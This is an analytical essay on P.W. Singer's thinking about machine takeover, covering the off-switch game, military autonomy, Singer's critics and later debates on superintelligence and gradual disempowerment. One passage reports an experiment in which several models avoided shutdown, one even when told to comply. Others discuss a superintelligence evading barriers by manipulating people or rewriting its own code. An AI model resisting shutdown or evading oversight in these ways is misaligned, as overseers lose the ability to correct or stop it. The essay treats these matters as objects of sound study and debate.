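In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine has reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it may be unsure what that is. It can carry out a planned action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

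Suppose, for illustration, that the robot sees an 80 percent chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 20 percent chance that it does 20 worth of harm. Its options are then worth

- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for a person who always decides correctly: 0.8 × 10 = 8

Waiting is best because the person stops the action only when it would do harm. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, and the robot should still wait if *e* is below one-third. If the robot is 95 percent sure that the action is good, the limit falls to just under one-tenth. A robot that is certain has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake. This is a problem for traditional AI designs, in which the machine takes its goal as given.

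The researchers concluded that designers should make machines uncertain about their objectives. They acknowledged that machines should not always defer to people. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not let the child switch it off. Their calculations also assumed particular patterns of belief and human error, which *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls typically unrealistic and replaces with a more general treatment. A deeper limit is that the robot in the model already has the goal of doing what is best for the person. If a machine's only goal were to compute digits of pi, a person's decision to switch it off would give it no useful information.

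Tests of real models have given mixed results. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When instructed to comply, o3 avoided it in 2 percent of runs and GPT-5 in none, but Grok 4 still did so in 72 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening.

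Thorstad therefore hesitates to treat the experiment as strong evidence that models resist shutdown when the request and the reasons for it are clear. Nothing harmful was at stake in the task, and most of the stubborn resistance came from a single model. His caution is reasonable, but the results are only partly comforting, because a fail-safe that works when instructions are perfectly clear may not work in an emergency, when they often aren't.

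### Getting round every barrier

Singer himself raised the most serious objection, which was that a superintelligent machine "would figure out a way around each of these barriers". It could manipulate people into supplying what it needed and might rewrite its own software. He also did not think anyone could count on it to be kind, since humanity had produced both Gandhi and Hitler.

If each of the four conditions had a one-in-ten chance of being met, and they were independent, the chance of all four would be one in ten thousand. But if superintelligence brings the other three with it, the chance of a takeover is close to the chance of superintelligence alone.

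The objection is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that the machine can overcome any obstacle and has some reason to get round the barriers. Whitby's point that intelligence is not the same as power still applies, and even a brilliant plan takes time if it requires factories and power stations. Singer's conditions seem most useful for the "semi-super-intelligent" robots he mentioned to Gizmodo. Fail-safes and dependence on people can restrain machines that are not yet clever enough to defeat them, which gives people a chance to find and correct dangerous goals before building anything more capable. People could also waste that chance by coming to rely on the machines too heavily to switch them off, a danger closer to the one that led Singer to prefer *The Matrix* to *The Terminator* as a guide.

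## Between enthusiasts and sceptics, then and since

### Dependence instead of revolt

At the end of his *Slate* article, Singer described *The Matrix*, a series of films in which machines keep people in a simulated world, as a better guide to a machine takeover than *The Terminator*, though he did not expect people to end up in pods. He thought people already live inside a web of technology that few of them understand and most barely notice, and that it increasingly dominates how they work, communicate and fight. He asked why machines would bother to plot a takeover "when we already can't do anything important without them".

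The idea is at least as old as the industrial age. In his mid-nineteenth-century essay *Darwin among the Machines*, Samuel Butler urged people to destroy every machine immediately. He wrote that objecting that this was impossible would prove that "the mischief is already done". Nikola Danaylov, a singularity blogger, quoted the passage in *Dawn of the Kill-Bots* (2009).

Dependence alone doesn't give a machine power, though. A city can't do without its sewers, but they don't govern it. Dependence becomes something like a takeover only if people also hand decisions over to machines, and then find that taking them back would mean giving up more than they are willing to lose.

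Singer did cover the first step. Major Rosenblatt's law-journal review, also titled *Wired for War*, credited him with fair treatment of the human tendency to defer to a machine's judgement. In a 2020 interview with Task & Purpose, *Futurist P.W. Singer on military computing, the mind-blowing rise of AI*, Singer gave the example of a program for military command posts that recommended routes by expected casualties instead of travel time. Singer, the son of a military lawyer, called the program "a court-martial waiting to happen", since an officer who ignores its advice and loses soldiers will have to explain why.

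The revolution Singer cared about was a change in who fights wars. In Berch and Singer he told his readers that humankind's "5,000 year old monopoly on the fighting of war" was breaking down in their lifetimes. In The Network Portrait he called the drone pilot's new working day "a singularity, so to speak", but that is a different change. A pilot in Nevada is still a person fighting a war, though from a safer place, so the monopoly remains. It breaks when a machine chooses and attacks a target by itself, which very few machines did in 2009.

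In Defense One's *The AI revolution is already here* (2024), Singer described the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone that can find, identify and attack 64 types of Russian target on its own. It operates where Russian jamming stops other drones from working. John Payne, the reader who doubted the singularity, had anticipated this in Berch and Singer. When Singer mentioned that opponents were trying to jam the links to American drones, Payne replied that jamming was helping to push drones towards autonomy.

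Singer's singularity is unusually concrete, because anyone can check whether the pilot's working day has changed. But his use of the word drops what made Vinge's idea alarming, that nobody could foresee what came afterwards. Singer foresaw a good deal. For instance, he asked whether a pilot walking to work in Nevada is a military target, a question the Bayesian Investor Blog noted in its 2010 review, *Wired for War*. The question is hard, but lawyers can work on it using existing law.

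### Kurzweil, Joy and Quiggin

People who took superhuman AI seriously in the 2000s disagreed about whether it would come, whether it would be good and what to do in the meantime. Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, agreed with Kurzweil that it would come but disagreed with him on the other two questions. In his 2000 *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030, which he thought would be enough for the machines Kurzweil had in mind. A millionfold gain in thirty years is a doubling every eighteen months, so Joy's arithmetic, unlike Singer's, fits the usual versions of Moore's law.

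Joy most feared machines and organisms that could copy themselves, because one accident or attacker could then do almost unlimited damage. He urged researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. In 2001 Kurzweil cited the discussion of Joy's essay as an example of the gap between people who expect progress to be linear and those who expect it to accelerate. The two men stayed on good terms. In Penguin Random House's *Praise for The Singularity Is Near*, Joy recommended the book to people who, like him, disagreed with Kurzweil "on the balance of promise and peril".

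Quiggin doubted the first step, writing in the 2005 review he posted as John Q that no exponential trend can continue indefinitely. If the trend of the time continued, transistors would be smaller than atoms within about fifteen years, and the industry had plans for only two or three more generations of chips, enough for perhaps a hundredfold gain. Payne mostly doubted the speed. He wrote that AI had always proved harder than people expected, but that he could believe in a singularity that took a century or two.

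Singer leaned towards Kurzweil here without committing himself. He told TechRadar that human-level machine intelligence might come "even sooner than most expect". He was more specific in the *Special Abu Muqawama Interview* (2009), on the blog of CNAS, a Washington defence think tank. A survey had asked scientists, and soldiers who had worked with robots, when the army would deploy a humanoid robot equivalent to an infantryman. On average, the scientists said 2020 and the soldiers 2025. Singer thought they were wrong, heavily stressing the word "equivalent". He also said that today's young officers would probably live to discuss robots and counterinsurgency with an AI that could quote the experts. He was right on both counts, since no army has such an infantryman and any good language model can hold that conversation.

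Singer mostly reported what others thought about whether thinking machines would be good. Many of his interviewees compared robots to the steam engine or the computer. Many others compared them to the atomic bomb and thought people might come to regret inventing them. Robert Finkelstein, a pioneer of military robots, told him the technology could end humanity or end war forever. Singer's own worry was close to that of Joy, who had also written about the atomic scientists' regrets. He warned on the WELL that pushing ahead without weighing the harms would repeat those scientists' mistake. But he never drew Joy's conclusion, because he doubted that people could stop the research.

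Singer disagreed with all of them about what deserved attention. He told CNAS that he was "no Pollyanna on robotics", and that the machines already in use raised dilemmas of doctrine, politics and law well before anything like the Terminator arrived. Accountability mattered most to him. On the WELL he argued that responsibility should extend from the user in the field back to the inventor, and that armies perhaps ought not to use a system if nobody can establish who is responsible for it. One roboticist had recently got angry with him for suggesting this.

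### What reviewers made of the book

Reviewers disagreed about how enthusiastic Singer was. In *"Wired for War" Asks What Happens When Robots Kill for Us*, published on Gizmodo, the reviewer for the science-fiction site io9 found the book "very alarmist" at times and could not quite tell where Singer stood. Matthew Yglesias, in The American Conservative's *Killer Robots*, noted a "studiously neutral tone". The reviews page of Singer's website quotes *Foreign Affairs* on an enthusiasm that "becomes infectious".

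In American Scientist (2009), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson described "Wired for War" as effectively two books. He wrote that for the first 180 pages Singer hypes the technology like a "curbside barker" for the people who build it. In the second half, Singer becomes critical and asks farsighted questions, above all whether the prospect of a war without risk will tempt democracies into more wars. Gusterson found him too credulous even there. Singer repeated the claim that a Pentagon heat ray does no permanent harm, although much of the research was secret. He also praised drones for watching the back of a building for a "bad guy escaping", and Gusterson asked how an operator thousands of miles away could tell a fighter from a frightened civilian.

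The book's discussion of Moore's law falls within those first 180 pages. Page 99 Test (2009), a blog about the ninety-ninth page of new books, printed a passage from it. Singer wrote that a transistor cost about five dollars in 1965 and that the same money bought five million by 2005. At that rate, the number doubles about every 22 months and grows about 15,000-fold in 25 years. Gusterson did not discuss the billionfold forecast, but it supports his complaint, because Singer's book included the figures that would have corrected it.

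Gusterson blamed the weakness on the people Singer had talked to, most of whom were soldiers or built robots for them. The chapter "The Refuseniks" covers roboticists who refuse military money, a small-scale version of what Joy had asked for. Gusterson noted that it is the shortest chapter in the book and found it superficial. He compared the result to a study of the ethics of nuclear weapons by someone who had never spoken to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

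Gusterson, Yglesias, io9, the Bayesian Investor Blog and Kara.Reviews all read *Wired for War* as a book about war. Only Kara.Reviews' *Review of Wired for War* mentions the singularity, as one of several questions Singer raised about what would follow if machines gained general intelligence. None of the five reviews names Kurzweil or Joy.

Writers interested in the singularity were friendly to the book but said little about the subject either. The Kurzweil Library lists *Wired for War* under "good books". *H+ Magazine*, which covered the use of technology to enhance people, called it "exciting, fascinating and frightening", according to Singer's website. A reviewer on the Bayesian Investor Blog, which often covers AI, thought Singer had chosen his topics well but offered few answers, and complained that Singer gave only three paragraphs to electromagnetic pulses, which can disable electronics.

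Danaylov connected the two subjects himself, without mentioning Singer in the part of his series about the singularity. He argued that arming robots does not by itself threaten humanity, but that a large enough war could delay or prevent the singularity. He added that a conflict with AI near that point could leave people extinct or subservient, because by then they would depend completely on the machines. His argument relies on the scenarios in both of Singer's films, since people could not resist the revolt once they were dependent.

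### From *Burn-In* to nuclear weapons

In 2020 Singer and August Cole published *Burn-In*, a novel about an FBI agent who works with a police robot. When Task & Purpose asked whether he was hopeful about AI, Singer said people might one day have to decide whether to fight or salute their "metal masters", but he expected an industrial revolution in his lifetime, not a revolt. He cited an Oxford study of 702 occupations that put 47 percent of American jobs at risk over twenty years. He thought that stories of robot revolt had distorted policy and that rich men had put more than $5 billion into fighting an existential threat from robots.

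He had also grown warier of dates since forecasting a billionfold gain in 25 years. The novel gives no year for its events, partly because a date "doesn't age well", as Arthur C. Clarke found with *2001*.

Another of his remarks fits badly with his first condition for a takeover. He said the American military had concluded that unmanned systems have the same right of self-defence as crewed ones and may shoot back at an attacker. In 2009 he had argued that a survival instinct would defeat the purpose of a military robot. A rule that lets a drone return fire permits a machine to use force to protect itself, although the rule is not an instinct.

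Since 2023 Singer has written a good deal about the risks of military AI but apparently nothing devoted to superintelligence. The recent articles in P.W. Singer's *Full Site Text*, an index from June 2026, are mostly about drones, China, space and deception in war. In New America's *Peter Singer* (2024), he raised the question of "machine permissibility", meaning what the machine itself, rather than its user, may do. In *An Army of Humans and Machines Working Together*, Singer (2025) predicted that machines would work for soldiers, work alongside them and replace them in some roles.

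His article for Defense One, the most pointed of these, drew on Israeli soldiers' accounts of Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to Hamas. It reportedly marked about 37,000 people with an error rate of about 10 percent, which would mean around 3,700 mistakes if that rate held for the whole list. Singer insisted that people were as accountable as before, because they had chosen to tolerate the errors and had decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable.

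That is right about blame, but it leaves out how little time people may have to exercise judgement. A related system, Gospel, produced target lists more than fifty times faster than a team of intelligence officers. Someone approving targets at that pace can still reject one, but has hardly any chance to find out whether they should. Singer described this dependence in 2009, and it can grow even while a person remains formally responsible for every decision.

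In June 2026 Singer wrote about nuclear weapons in an essay for AI Frontiers, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. A study at King's College London had found that language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. Singer replied that no government would give a model the choice. He argued that a machine would have no data on fighting a nuclear war to learn from, and that an enemy might manipulate its inputs. He added that political leaders think too highly of their own judgement to let an AI pick a Supreme Court nominee, let alone order a launch. He also cited a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

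He thought AI could make people more likely to start such a war themselves, by confusing them about an enemy's strength, by guiding missiles that leave leaders under ten minutes to respond, and by feeding an arms race. He connected the arms race to the singularity, arguing that leaders would not accept falling behind in AI because they fear that whoever gets ahead might stay ahead forever. They have accepted large gaps in other weapons. Germany went to war in 1914 although it had launched only 17 capital ships to Britain's 29 between 1908 and 1912, and China deters the United States with about 16 percent as many warheads. He accepted that an AI which darts ahead "could conceivably become infinitely better than its competition", but he thought the fear was dangerous whether or not it was justified, so belief in something like Good's intelligence explosion could help cause a war even if no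 explosion happened.

Singer's reassurance about nuclear launch covers only a deliberate decision to delegate it to machines. A president who keeps the decision may still rely on machines for the warning, the estimate of the damage and the list of options. In 2009 Singer thought people could do nothing important without machines, but by 2026 he was saying they would keep the most important decision to themselves. Both can be true, but if so, keeping the decision is less reassuring than it seems.

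### Superintelligence in today's debate

Other military writers have been less reluctant to discuss superintelligence. In *The Demise of Natural-Born Killers through Human-Machine Teamings Yet to Come* (Marine Corps University Press, 2023), Zweibelson started from the same human monopoly on war but took the idea much further. In his account, a person is at first "in the loop" and approves what the machine does. Later the person is "on the loop", watching and able to interrupt. Finally people fall "off the loop" because they are too slow to follow. He borrowed a comparison from Elon Musk, who thought human speech would sound as slow as whale song to an advanced AI.

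Zweibelson suggested that this could be the last revolution in warfare that people start, since a superintelligent machine might think about war in ways people could not understand. He discussed the singularity by name in a military journal, whereas Singer had feared for his career over the subject of ordinary robots. Zweibelson was more cautious than Kurzweil about timing. He put AI that matches people at every task decades away, "if ever possible", and contrasted it with narrow programs that fail when the rules of a game change. That contrast has quickly become dated, because the models METR now tests work across many kinds of task.

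Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the danger is much closer. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers cannot reliably choose an AI system's goals, because they grow it through training instead of designing it piece by piece. They think a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would use the world's resources to pursue them, and that people would not survive even if it did not hate them. They want governments to agree to stop the development of superintelligence.

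Singer agrees with more of this than his jokes about the Terminator suggest. He conceded in 2009 that a superintelligent machine would find a way around every barrier, and in 2024 he wrote that neither an AI nor its operator can explain why it decided as it did. He differs over how likely superintelligence is and whether a ban could work. He told readers of Defense One that campaigns against killer robots and AI research failed because "the tech is just too darn useful". Yet he had earlier pointed out, in Berch and Singer, that countries banned blinding lasers and biological weapons even though they might be useful in war.

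Usefulness can't settle the matter. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a machine that kills its owners is useful to nobody. But it is hard to get rival leaders to believe this at the same time, and Singer's account of the arms race explains why they might not. A leader who expects the winner to stay ahead forever has a strong reason to keep building while others hesitate.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold views closer to Singer's in 2020. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because organisations were slow to adapt. They do not think superintelligence is a useful basis for policy and would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse. Like them, Singer compares AI to the industrial revolution, sees the focus on superintelligence as a distraction and thinks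 people need to stay in charge. But he does not think AI is normal, writing that nobody had to debate what a bow and arrow could be allowed to do on its own.

Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI, Singer's subject, out of their analysis. Their case for slow change is weaker there. A hospital can wait until it trusts a new system, but an army that is losing its drones to jamming has a strong reason to switch to ones that need no operator.

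The closest match to Singer's *Matrix* argument is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. They argue that people could lose control of their future without any machine seizing it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that need disappears, and voting or spending money may not make up for the influence people lose. The loss could be permanent even if each step looked reasonable to whoever took it.

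Singer worried that people cannot manage without machines. Kulveit and colleagues supply much of what his argument lacked with their concern that institutions will no longer need people. Dependence on a government is tolerable while the government also depends on its citizens. Yglesias made this point about the military in his review of Singer's book for The American Conservative. He wrote that soldiers' families and friends support restraint, while arms manufacturers have long favoured an aggressive foreign policy, so replacing soldiers with machines shifts power towards those who profit from war.

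Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that this outcome is certain. People might keep control if they own the machines, or if the machines faithfully represent their interests. Singer's remedy is to hold a human responsible for each decision. That helps when someone has set Lavender's threshold too low, but it helps much less when people lose influence through thousands of separate decisions, even if someone is willing to answer for each one.
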